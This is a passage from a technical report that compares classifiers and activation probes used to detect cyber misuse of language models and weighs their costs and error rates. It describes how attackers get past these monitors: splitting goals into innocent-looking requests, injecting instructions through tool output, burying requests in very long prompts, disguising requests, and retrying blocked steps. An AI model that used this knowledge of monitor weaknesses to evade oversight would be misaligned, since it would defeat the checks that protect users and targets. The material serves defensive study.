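Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, however good the classifier was. Automated tests alone weren't enough, because a team can end up tuning its system to a limited set of known attacks.

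### What carries over from chemistry to cyber

All eight questions and the constitution concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the general design should also work against cyber misuse. An agent's command, like a disguised answer, is easier to judge alongside the request that led to it, and a cascade saves money on any subject where most traffic is clearly harmless.

The figures are much less likely to carry over. Few people ask Claude about nerve agents for any reason, so a classifier can be strict about them and still interrupt only one request in 2,000. But network scans, passwords and crashes come up constantly in ordinary software work. Even in the weapons tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which suggests that its mistakes would affect specialists most. The threshold is also hard to transfer, because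 a setting that refuses 0.1% of ordinary chats could refuse a very different share of coding sessions.

A cascade saves less when more traffic reaches the second stage. If a coding service passed on half of its traffic instead of a tenth, the cost of the two-stage design above would nearly double, from 0.43 to 0.83 units.

The attacks differ too. The red-teamers needed eight detailed written answers, while a cyber attacker may need an agent to work through hundreds of steps. A long session gives the classifier more chances to catch the attack, but it gives the attacker more room to spread out the harmful parts. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers, they cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, a limit a coding agent can exceed by reading a few large files.

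Finally, whether help with an exploit is misuse can depend on whether the user has permission to test the target, which isn't true of instructions for making a nerve agent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest future work on synthetic examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, but these wouldn't help when two requests differ only in whether the user has permission.

### OpenAI's topical classifier and safety reasoner

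OpenAI uses the same monitor design for biology and for cybersecurity, so its results give some idea of how much harder cybersecurity is to monitor. The monitor is a cascade. Its first stage is a topical classifier that decides only whether the content concerns cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic trains its first stage to pick out likely jailbreaks. A student's cybersecurity homework and an attacker's plan should therefore both go on to OpenAI's second stage. Identifying the topic is easier for a small model than spotting jailbreaks, and an attacker has to hide the whole subject to get past the classifier. But this approach also sends on far more harmless content, so the second stage has to make nearly all the judgments about harm.

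The second stage, the safety reasoner, decides which part of OpenAI's cyber taxonomy, if any, applies to each generated response, and blocks the response if that part is high-risk. OpenAI used this design for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and compares the reasoner to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it released for classifying content according to a written policy.

The activation classifiers that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra also act as a second topical classifier, alongside an updated version of the older one. If either flags the content, the reasoner examines it. An attacker therefore has to get past both classifiers to avoid the reasoner, but the reasoner has more content to examine.

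OpenAI tested the complete cascade on a deliberately difficult set of expert-checked examples. These included borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, examples from the company's investigators, and synthetic examples. The table gives the recall.

| What the monitor checked | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Generated response | 89.7% | 79.8% |
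| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

So the monitor missed about one in five of the cyber cases and one in twenty of the biology cases. The two test sets may not be equally hard, but such a wide gap between two uses of the same design is a good reason not to assume that Anthropic's weapons results hold for cyber.

If "overall" counts cases the monitor caught from either the prompt or the response, checking prompts added 5.1 percentage points in biology but only 0.8 in cyber. When the monitor caught a cyber case from the prompt, it nearly always caught it from the response too. Checking prompts can still stop a harmful answer earlier, but in cyber it catches few cases that checking responses would miss.

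OpenAI reports neither precision (the share of flagged cases that are harmful) nor a false positive rate for this test. Recall alone cannot show how well the monitor tells attackers from defenders, since a monitor that flagged everything would have 100% recall. The result also covers only the monitor, whereas outside testers have attacked the whole system.

OpenAI reports that it improved how GPT-6 Astra's safeguards handle context across conversations. This addresses a weakness of exchange classifiers, which can miss a plan that a user splits between separate chats.

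### Guard models and general models

Some companies sell or give away guard models, small classifiers already trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A developer can use one of these or prompt a general language model to do the same job. In July 2025, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that asking GPT-4 whether a request was harmful worked better than all five specialised products it ranked. GPT-4 caught 86.8% of plainly worded harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. NeMo, the best of the five, caught 79.5% and wrongly flagged 18.9%. The study tested only single prompts and didn't cover the classifiers that AI developers run on their own services.

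*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) extended the comparison to whole agent sessions. Its benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic sessions with two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in an email or other tool output, and the agent obeys it as if the user had written it. The harmful goals include phishing and data theft, but the benchmark isn't limited to cyber misuse.

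The benchmark also measures whether an alert comes at the right time. In one 72-message session, the agent drafts a fake email from a company's IT department and, at message 25, commits to sending it. It then collects the passwords employees send back, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alert counts as timely only if the monitor's first flag falls inside the harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to something harmful (message 25) until it carries out the final goal (message 68).

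The table compares two guard models with three ways of prompting Gemma 4, a general model from Google with 26 billion parameters. Each result uses a threshold that flags at most 10% of harmless sessions. The decomposition results leave out a harder set with unrelated requests mixed in.

| Monitor | Decomposition: caught | Decomposition: timely | Injection: caught | Injection: timely |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
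| Gemma, latest message only | 80.7% | 35.0% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Gemma, whole conversation, judging overall intent | 97.5% | 15.4% | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
| Gemma, whole conversation, judging latest action | 95.3% | 45.7% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 83.4% | 41.6% | 49.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 with the benchmark's policy | 89.5% | 45.9% | 52.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 69.3% | 26.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% |

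General models still outperform specialized classifiers, but the gap is fairly small for misuse by the user. When Llama Guard 4 was given the benchmark's policy instead of its own standard categories, it caught 89.5% of decomposition attacks, about six percentage points less than the best all-round Gemma monitor, and was just as timely. It did far worse on injections. Its categories describe harmful content, and none covers an agent acting on instructions its user never gave.

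Size doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3.5, a general model with only 4 billion parameters, matched the 89.5% that the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored on decomposition, and it caught 72.9% of injections. The format of the sessions doesn't explain the difference either, because rearranging the messages hardly changed the guards' scores. Pramod and colleagues did not test the newest guards, which are designed for agent sessions.

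Constitutional classifiers fall between guard models and prompted general models. They start as general language models and then get specialised training, and Mariaccia and colleagues counted them as support for the general approach. Comparing the two groups therefore provides little evidence about the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI run.

### What the monitor reads and remembers

Pramod and colleagues also varied how much of the session the monitor could read. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful session above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For decomposition attacks, reading the whole conversation raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.09 in all nine models they tested both ways. This is expected, since the attack works by making each message look innocent on its own.

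Memory did not help the monitor catch injections when it was asked about the overall intent of the conversation. Gemma scored an AUC of 0.52 on that question, barely better than chance, because the malicious instruction also appears in harmless sessions, where the agent ignores it, and Gemma reacted to the instruction either way. When the researchers asked about the agent's latest action instead, AUC rose to 0.985. A classifier that screens a malware analyst's work faces the same problem, since malicious content appears in legitimate analysis too.

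Most untimely alerts came too early. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 were reactions to preparation, such as drafting the phishing email or looking for a target's credentials. A company trying to stop an attacker could welcome an alert at that point, so the timeliness scores understate how useful these monitors would be against misuse. The scores still matter for legitimate testers, who also draft phishing emails and whose work an early block would stop before they had done anything wrong.

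The timeliness scores also depend heavily on the threshold. The researchers picked the best permitted threshold using the same sessions on which they reported results. When they chose it from a separate sample of harmless sessions, the threshold was too loose, and the monitor flagged 13% of harmless sessions. Gemma's timely share on all the decomposition attacks, with the whole conversation and a focus on the latest action, fell from 43% to 21%, below the 33% it had with only the latest message.

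Monitors often flagged sessions in which the agent had done nothing harmful. To test this, the researchers took harmful sessions and replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal. On most models, monitors that focused on the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these sessions. Monitors that focused on overall intent flagged more than 80% on nine of ten models, and usually treated the refusal itself as suspicious. These alerts prevent no harm because the agent has already refused, but a refused attempt may still be useful evidence for offline monitoring.

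Reading more text and reasoning at length both cost money. The computation needed to reread the whole conversation at every step grows roughly with the square of the number of messages, unless the monitor can reuse earlier processing, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Asking Gemma for step-by-step reasoning made its output 49 to 80 times as long and raised its AUC by at most 0.036. Asking Qwen3.6, another general model, to do the same made its output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered its AUC. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always improve results, but these tests don't show whether it helps OpenAI's safety reasoner, which is trained specially for the job.

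The benchmark has some weaknesses as evidence about real attacks. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' actions and simulated the tools' outputs. Language models also marked where the harm began in the decomposition sessions. In a check of 40 sessions, two of these models chose the same message only 67.5% of the time.

The biggest obstacle to using these prompted monitors for blocking is that they were allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% that Anthropic used to set its thresholds. Pramod and colleagues tried a 2% limit on Gemma's three main monitors, with two kinds of attack for each. In five of the six cases, no threshold could meet that limit because too many harmless sessions had received the highest scores.

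## Classifiers that read the model's internal activations

A text classifier has to process a conversation that the served model has already processed. An activation probe avoids this duplicate work by reading the numbers that the served model computes anyway. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, linear probes, the simplest kind, did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the served model, and they added almost no computation. Retraining the served model's last layer as a detector worked better than the probes and beat separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

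### Why activations are cheap to read

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts these numbers, called activations, using the tokens that came before. By the middle of the stack, the activations for the word "wipe" can also carry information about what the user wants to wipe and why.

Alfano and colleagues built the Iris Cyber Probe for Beam, Reflection AI's own model. Iris reads 5,120 numbers per token from one layer of Beam and does about 690,000 arithmetic operations on them. Beam uses about 23 billion parameters per token. At the usual two operations per parameter, that is 46 billion operations, roughly 67,000 times as many as Iris does. Kimi K3, one of the text monitors in the same study, uses 104 billion parameters per token, so reading a session once with Kimi takes more computation than Beam needs to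 process it.

### From activations to a score

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For token *t*, with activations *x*ₜ, weights *w* and a constant *b*, the score is

*s*ₜ = *w* · *x*ₜ + *b*.

The logistic function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, which the developer can treat as a probability of harm:

*p*ₜ = σ(*s*ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*ₜ)).

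A score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of 1 gives 0.73. For Beam, a linear probe would have only 5,121 parameters.

Scores for single tokens are noisy, because many words look alarming for an instant. The simplest remedy is to average the last *K* scores:

*s̄*ₜ = (*s*ₜ + *s*ₜ₋₁ + … + *s*ₜ₋ₖ₊₁) / *K*.

An exponential moving average does a similar job without a fixed window. It adds α times the new score to (1 − α) times the previous average, so older tokens count for less and less.

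Suppose a user writes "First kill the process, then wipe every backup". "Kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a program. The scores below are invented. The window is three tokens, and the alert threshold is 1.0.

| Token | Score | Average of last three |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| kill | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| the | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| process | −2.5 | −0.7 |
| then | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| wipe | 0.9 | −0.7 |
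| every | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| backup | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Without smoothing, the probe raises a false alarm at "kill". Smoothing prevents this but causes a short delay. The average first crosses the threshold at "backup", while the unsmoothed score had already crossed it at "every". A longer window would suppress more noise and delay the alert further.

### Training on the tokens that matter

A probe scores every token, but its training labels usually cover whole passages. If training treated every token in a harmful passage as equally harmful, it would also raise the scores of words like "the" and "then". Cunningham and colleagues introduced a loss that puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring tokens, and Iris uses a variant of it.

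For a token with score *s*, the ordinary loss ℓ is −log σ(*s*) if the label is harmful and −log(1 − σ(*s*)) if it is harmless. The loss for the passage is a weighted average,

*L* = Σ αₜ ℓ(*s*ₜ, *y*), with αₜ = e^(*s*ₜ/η) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/η),

where *y* is the label and the "temperature" η sets how sharply the weights favour high scores. Applied to the smoothed scores in the example, a temperature of 0.5 would give "backup" about 76% of the weight. At 0.1, the setting for Iris, "backup" would get nearly all of it.

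This trains the probe to produce a high score somewhere in a harmful passage and to lower the highest score in a harmless one, which is the score most likely to cause a false alarm. Iris's training treats the weights as fixed during each update, so it can reduce the loss only by changing the scores.

### How long prompts defeat a simple average

A coding agent's session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a method that works on short prompts may fail at that length. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes, mostly on short prompts, to spot harmful cyber requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested the probes on requests buried in, or attached to, very large amounts of code. The comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

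A linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of the long attacks. In a 900,000-token prompt, a 30-token request accounts for only 1 in 30,000 of the tokens averaged.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a learned one. It first turns each token's activations into a shorter list of features *z*ᵢ, and then computes

*u* = Σ e^(*q* · *z*ᵢ) (*v* · *z*ᵢ) / Σ e^(*q* · *z*ᵢ),

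where *q* determines how much each token counts and *v* determines what it contributes. The system can update both sums as each token arrives, so it never has to reread the prompt.

This only delays the dilution. If each of the request's 30 tokens counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary token, the request gets 97% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but 3% in a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

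Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids dilution, but every harmless token adds another chance of a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues' preferred design computes an attention-weighted average inside each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. The table compares the designs with each other and with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a text classifier.

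| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Highest single token | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
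| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

Training the attention probe on long prompts also fixed the problem. The probe then missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. But this training cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' fast memory.

For the weighted error in the last column, the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. It counted a false alarm on a harmless security question as less than half as bad as a missed attack. A probe tuned this way avoids flagging ordinary programmers but wrongly flags some security workers.

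In Kramár and colleagues' results, one probe had an error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash, although they write that this probe outperforms all the language models. The ten-token-window probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, while Flash flagged 14.1%. But when another model had disguised the harmful requests, the probe missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%.

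### What Iris remembers

Iris deals with long sessions by keeping a small memory that it updates at every token. It first compresses Beam's 5,120 activations into 64 features, a step that takes up about 94% of its 349,697 parameters. The features go into a minGRU, a simple kind of recurrent network whose memory is a list of 128 numbers. The update is

*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ *c*ₜ,

where *h* is the memory, *c*ₜ is new content computed from the current token, and *g*ₜ is a gate between 0 and 1, also computed from the token. Each of the 128 numbers has its own gate. When a gate stays near 0.001, about 90% of the old value survives the next 100 tokens, and when it opens to 1, the new content replaces the old value completely. A final linear step turns the memory into a score.

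Unlike a fixed window, the gates can keep a suspicious fact from an early message while ignoring thousands of tokens of log output. The computation per token stays the same however long the session gets. With this memory, the best version of Iris didn't need smoothing.

Alfano and colleagues compared this design with five others, including a probe with no memory, which scored each token from Beam's activations alone. The probe detected 83.3% of harmful passages, compared with 93.1% for Iris, though it also flagged slightly fewer harmless ones. The difference was much smaller for whole sessions, where the probe detected 92.7% and Iris 94.1%. A probe with no memory can do this well because Beam's activations already carry information about earlier text.

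Memory helped only with plenty of training data. The two designs performed about equally when trained on 10,000 labelled passages, but Iris performed better with more. Its full training set had 1,041,072 labelled passages from 52,387 sessions, about 2.1 billion tokens, and its results were still improving at that size.

The kind of training data mattered as well as the amount. A probe trained only on synthetic sessions did well on new synthetic sessions but scored 0.698 on sessions from real deployment and outside vendors. This score summarises detection at false positive rates up to 10%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the team replaced some of the synthetic data with examples from those sources, keeping the total about the same, the score rose to 0.836.

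### One threshold for requests, another for assistance

Iris scores both what the user asks for and what the model does, and harmless text gets a different range of scores in each case. A single threshold would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. The researchers therefore set a separate reference threshold for each, at the score that flagged a fixed share of harmless passages.

This doesn't yet control how often the probe interrupts harmless sessions. The test sessions averaged about 19 scored passages. If each harmless passage had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 61% of harmless sessions would have at least one. False alarms tend to cluster, so the real figure would be lower, but still far too high for a working service.

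So the team shifted both thresholds by the same amount, δ, until the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set (data kept aside for such choices). A passage with highest token score *s* has the margin *s* − *b*, where *b* is the reference threshold for its kind. The probe flags the session if any passage's margin is at least δ. The team repeated the procedure with a limit of 1%.

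### Iris against text monitors

The table compares Iris with three general language models that received the written cyber policy as a prompt. All thresholds come from the 5% setting. The isolated requests are single prompts from CyberSecEval, a public test by Meta. The ordinary coding sessions come from a public collection of real users' work with coding agents.

| | Iris | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
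|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% | 60.6% | 52.0% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 3.5% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% | 90.7% | 85.8% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| Harmful isolated requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Harmless isolated requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
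| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.09% |

In the main comparison, Iris detected 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi detected 72.7%. This slightly overstates Iris's advantage, because Iris also flagged more harmless passages. The comparison with GLM at the 1% setting is fairer, because both classifiers flagged about 1.6% of harmless passages. At that setting, Iris detected 65.0% of the harmful passages and GLM detected 36.8%.

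The Iris probe outperforms Kimi mainly at finding where in a session the harm occurs. At this setting, Kimi flagged almost as many of the harmful sessions as Iris did, so Iris would add little accuracy for an operator who plans to end any flagged session. It would be much more useful to an operator who wants to stop a particular command. The gap was widest for harmful assistance from the model, of which Iris detected 92.4% and Kimi 67.5%. Iris detected 94.7% of harmful requests and Kimi 84.9%. At the stricter 1% setting, Iris also led on whole sessions, detecting 80.2% to Kimi's 64.9%.

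Iris gets this precision from training on labels for individual passages. Otherwise identical probes trained with one label per session were slightly better at identifying harmful sessions (0.958 against Iris's 0.947 on the same 0.5-to-1 measure) but much worse at locating harmful requests (0.641 against 0.900).

Even Iris is less precise in harmful sessions, where it flagged 21.0% of the harmless passages, compared with 0.8% of passages in sessions that were harmless throughout. Some of the passages in that 21.0% were labeled harmless by mistake. Flagging the rest would interfere with a system meant to let the model continue after it has refused.

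Text monitors did better than the Iris probe on isolated requests at low false alarm rates. GLM detected almost as many harmful requests as Iris and flagged 3.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 5.7% for Iris. Text monitors also had fewer false alarms in ordinary coding, where Iris flagged about 18 of 3,217 sessions and Kimi flagged one. The coding test was easier for the text monitors because they judged each session whole, after it ended, while Iris had to score every token as it came, in sessions of up to a million tokens. Even so, Iris's extra false alarms would interrupt more customers' legitimate work if flagged sessions were stopped.

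Part of the gap between Iris and the language models may come from training. Iris learned from a million labels made by the same procedure as the test labels, including that procedure's conventions for unclear cases, while the language models had only a prompt. Alfano and colleagues didn't train a text classifier on the same labels, so the test doesn't establish that activations contain more information about misuse than text does. It does show that a tiny trained probe can match or beat a large prompted model on long agent sessions, using a small fraction of the computation.

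The results also vary with the source of the sessions, and those from real deployment are the better guide to everyday use. At the 5% setting, Iris flagged 6.9% of harmless deployment sessions and 2.5% of harmless synthetic ones. At the 1% setting, it detected 72.7% of harmful deployment sessions and 92.1% of harmful synthetic ones.

### Recorded attacks on Beam

Gray Swan, an AI security company, had attacked Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that adapts to what the model does. Across 88 harmful behaviours, 1,282 of Shade's 15,507 attempts (8.27%) succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful attempts with Iris switched on.

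Iris flagged 1,171 of the successes before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer. It missed the remaining 87, or 0.56% of all attempts. Counting only alerts before the answer raises this to 0.72%, the safer figure for an operator who can't retract text that has already reached the user.

The result looks weaker when counted by behaviour. Before monitoring, Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviours. Iris removed 93% of the successful attempts, but Shade still had an unflagged success on 16 of the 77 behaviours, so Iris fully blocked only 79% of them. The share of behaviours blocked matters more against an attacker who can make many attempts. Shade also received no feedback from Iris, so the replay does not measure what an attacker could do by adapting to the probe.

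### The cost of serving a probe

A probe needs almost no computation, but the service still has to move activations to it, schedule the work and wait for the scores. Alfano and colleagues built Iris into SGLang and vLLM, two programs for serving language models. They measured the effect in SGLang, running Beam on four NVIDIA B300 GPUs and releasing each token only after its score had arrived. The table gives the results with 64 simultaneous users.

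| | No probe | Probe shares a GPU | Probe on a fifth GPU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Loss of total output | – | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Output per GPU (no probe = 100) | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Median time to complete a response | 3.16 s | 3.72 s | 3.50 s |

The extra GPU cuts the loss of output to 0.6%, the paper's headline figure. But it also means using a quarter more GPUs, so output per GPU falls by about 20%. On these figures, a developer short of chips would get more output by sharing a GPU. A scoring GPU that served several copies of Beam might change this, but the team tested only one scoring GPU per copy.

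Users would notice the delay more than the lost output. With a shared GPU, the median response took 18% longer to complete, and the wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. For an agent that makes hundreds of calls to the model, the delay would be about half a second per call, or nearly a minute per 100 calls.

### When the probe is unsure

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. The system clears a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision.

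Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt, still had a slightly lower error than Flash alone. The saving is clear, but the gain in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars overlap. The combination works because the two monitors tend to fail on different prompts. Cunningham and colleagues found much the same when they averaged a probe with a text classifier.

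With two thresholds, the probe can flag a prompt by itself, unlike the probes in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. This is quick, but there is no second check to clear a harmless prompt that happens to score very high.

Google drew on this research to put probes for cyber misuse into its production Gemini service. The published tests cover only users' prompts, so they don't measure whether the probes can catch a model partway through a harmful answer. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

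### OpenAI's activation classifiers

The activation classifiers that OpenAI added with GPT-5.6 only trigger a further check, so a false alarm causes a short delay if that check clears the text. OpenAI can therefore make them more sensitive than a probe that blocks text by itself.

Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI described the company's method in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (November 2026). According to a summary by Alfano and colleagues, a small neural network extracts features from each token's activations, and an attention probe combines them, with a decay that gives older tokens less weight. The decay should limit the dilution that made Google's attention probe fail on long prompts. The labels cover whole turns of the conversation, so they are coarser than Iris's, which cover passages, but a classifier that only triggers a second check doesn't need to locate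 the harm as precisely.

An attention probe without the decay scored lowest of the six designs in the Iris study. At the 5% setting, it detected 88.4% of harmful passages and flagged 16.7% of harmless ones. OpenAI's version differs in the decay, the labels and the training data, so this result is at most weak evidence that it would also perform poorly.

OpenAI's system card gives no results for the activation classifiers alone or for the cascade without them, so people outside the company don't know how much these classifiers added.

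OpenAI also uses probes to monitor its own agents for misaligned behaviour. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places the probes at "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, before a language model that reviews activity and an agent that investigates it.

### A probe belongs to one model

A probe's weights are only meaningful for the model whose activations it learned from, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Even an update to the same model may make a probe less reliable. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that developers routinely compress their models or fine-tune them after release, while most studies test a probe only on the version it was built for. A text classifier is less affected because it can read any model's output.

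Only someone with access to a model's activations can run a probe. A security company that uses a model through a commercial API has to rely on the developer's probes or use its own text monitor.

Training a probe can be quick. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes inside a live model, and includes an example that detects toxic comments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Training on a sample of 2,000 comments took about four minutes on a laptop, nearly all of it spent collecting activations. The software saves the layer and token position that the probe learned from, so that the live version reads activations from the same place. The software can then stop an answer partway through.

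Good labels are much more expensive, but they keep most of their value when a developer replaces its model and the old probe becomes useless. Alfano and colleagues collected their training activations by running recorded sessions through Beam, including sessions that other models had produced. In one test, a probe trained on sessions generated by DeepSeek V4.1 scored 0.897 on sessions generated by Beam, compared with 0.926 for a probe trained on Beam's own sessions.

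## How error rates translate into misuse prevented

Recall and the false positive rate measure how a classifier performed on a set of test cases. How much misuse it prevents also depends on how rare misuse is, how often an attacker can try again, and what happens after it flags something.

The examples below assume a recall of 93%, close to Iris's result on harmful passages, and a false positive rate of 0.05%, taken from the share of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged in production. These and all other inputs without a named source are illustrative. The combination is generous, because at 93.1% recall Iris flagged 10.8% of the harmless passages in its test, although that test was much harder than ordinary traffic.

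### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 930 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and misses 70. It also flags 0.05% of the 99,999,000 harmless ones, which adds about 50,000 false alarms. Only 930 of the roughly 50,930 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct.

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of alarms that are true is

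*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When misuse is this rare, better recall barely changes the share of alarms that are true. Perfect recall would raise it from 1.8% to 2.0%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 3.6%. For half of the alarms to be true, the classifier could flag only about one in 108,000 harmless exchanges.

Computer security researchers knew about this base-rate problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If a detector flagged all 20, along with 1 in 100,000 of the harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be true. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 of the harmless records, only about 2% would be. Axelsson expected a human guard to start ignoring such alarms. An inline classifier acts on its alarms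 automatically, so the false ones disrupt harmless users.

A second stage can greatly increase the share of alarms that are true. Suppose it confirms 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones. About 884 true alarms and 1,000 false ones remain, so 47% are now true. Overall recall falls from 93% to about 88% (0.93 × 0.95). The table shows how much these results depend on the assumed base rate.

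| Harmful exchanges | True alarms, one stage | True alarms, two stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 65% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 8% |

The 2% is the most doubtful input. The only harmless exchanges that reach the second stage are those the first wrongly flagged, and many of these will be real security work. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 14% of harmless security questions in Google DeepMind's tests. If the second stage confirmed 14% of the first stage's false alarms, only 11% of the remaining alarms would be true.

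Even with 54 false alarms for every true one, blocking is worthwhile if helping an attacker does more than 54 times as much harm as interrupting a harmless user. Kramár and colleagues gave the rate of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. Because harmless exchanges vastly outnumber harmful ones, this weighting still makes each missed attack count for more than each false alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms.

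The right response to an alarm also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An alarm with a 2% chance of being true can justify a short pause for a second check, but it is poor grounds for closing someone's account.

### How common cyber misuse is

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample, drawn from a larger number of bans, includes only accounts with records detailed enough to classify. This count isn't a base rate, which would require knowing the total amount of misuse, including undetected misuse, and the total traffic.

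A classifier's flag rate can set a rough upper limit on the share of traffic that is harmful. If a classifier with 93% recall flags 0.05% of traffic, at most 0.054% of traffic can be harmful, even if every flag is correct. That limit is 54 times the base rate in the example above, so it rules out little. The calculation assumes that recall is the same on real misuse as in the test.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes OpenAI's method for estimating how often rare outputs occur. The company takes past conversations, has a new model rewrite the last response, and uses automated grading to find responses that break OpenAI's rules. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. This forecast counts only bad responses, so it excludes harmful requests that the model refuses, and it doesn't estimate cyber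 misuse. But it shows that a developer can measure events about as rare as those in the example.

Deciding what counts as misuse is part of the difficulty. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone, where requests to translate a text or modify code could be innocent or part of an attack. Two reviewers with the same logs could therefore estimate very different base rates of misuse.

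### What a 7% miss rate means for an attacker

An attacker who fails once can try again. If the classifier misses each attempt with an independent 7% chance, the probability that at least one of ten attempts gets through is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52%.

Kramár and colleagues applied the same formula to an attacking model that rewrote 100 harmful requests. The attacker had up to ten rounds per request and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. Even with this feedback, it succeeded less often than the formula predicted for simply repeating the first round. Defenders therefore can't assume that only adaptive attackers benefit from extra attempts.

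They applied the formula to each request separately. This matters because a 7% miss rate could mean either that every request has a 7% chance of passing on each attempt, or that 7% of requests always pass and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a blocked request achieves nothing, but an attacker who has found a request that passes can reuse it indefinitely.

Attacks with several steps are much harder if the classifier screens each step independently. If each exchange has a 7% chance of passing, three required exchanges would all pass about 0.03% of the time (0.07³), or once in about 2,900 runs. OpenAI relies on this effect when it argues that an attacker's costs increase exponentially if every turn needs its own jailbreak.

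That argument depends on whether a blocked attacker has to start over. An attacker who does would need about 2,900 runs on average. One who can retry just the blocked step would need about 14 tries per step, or 43 in total, and that total grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

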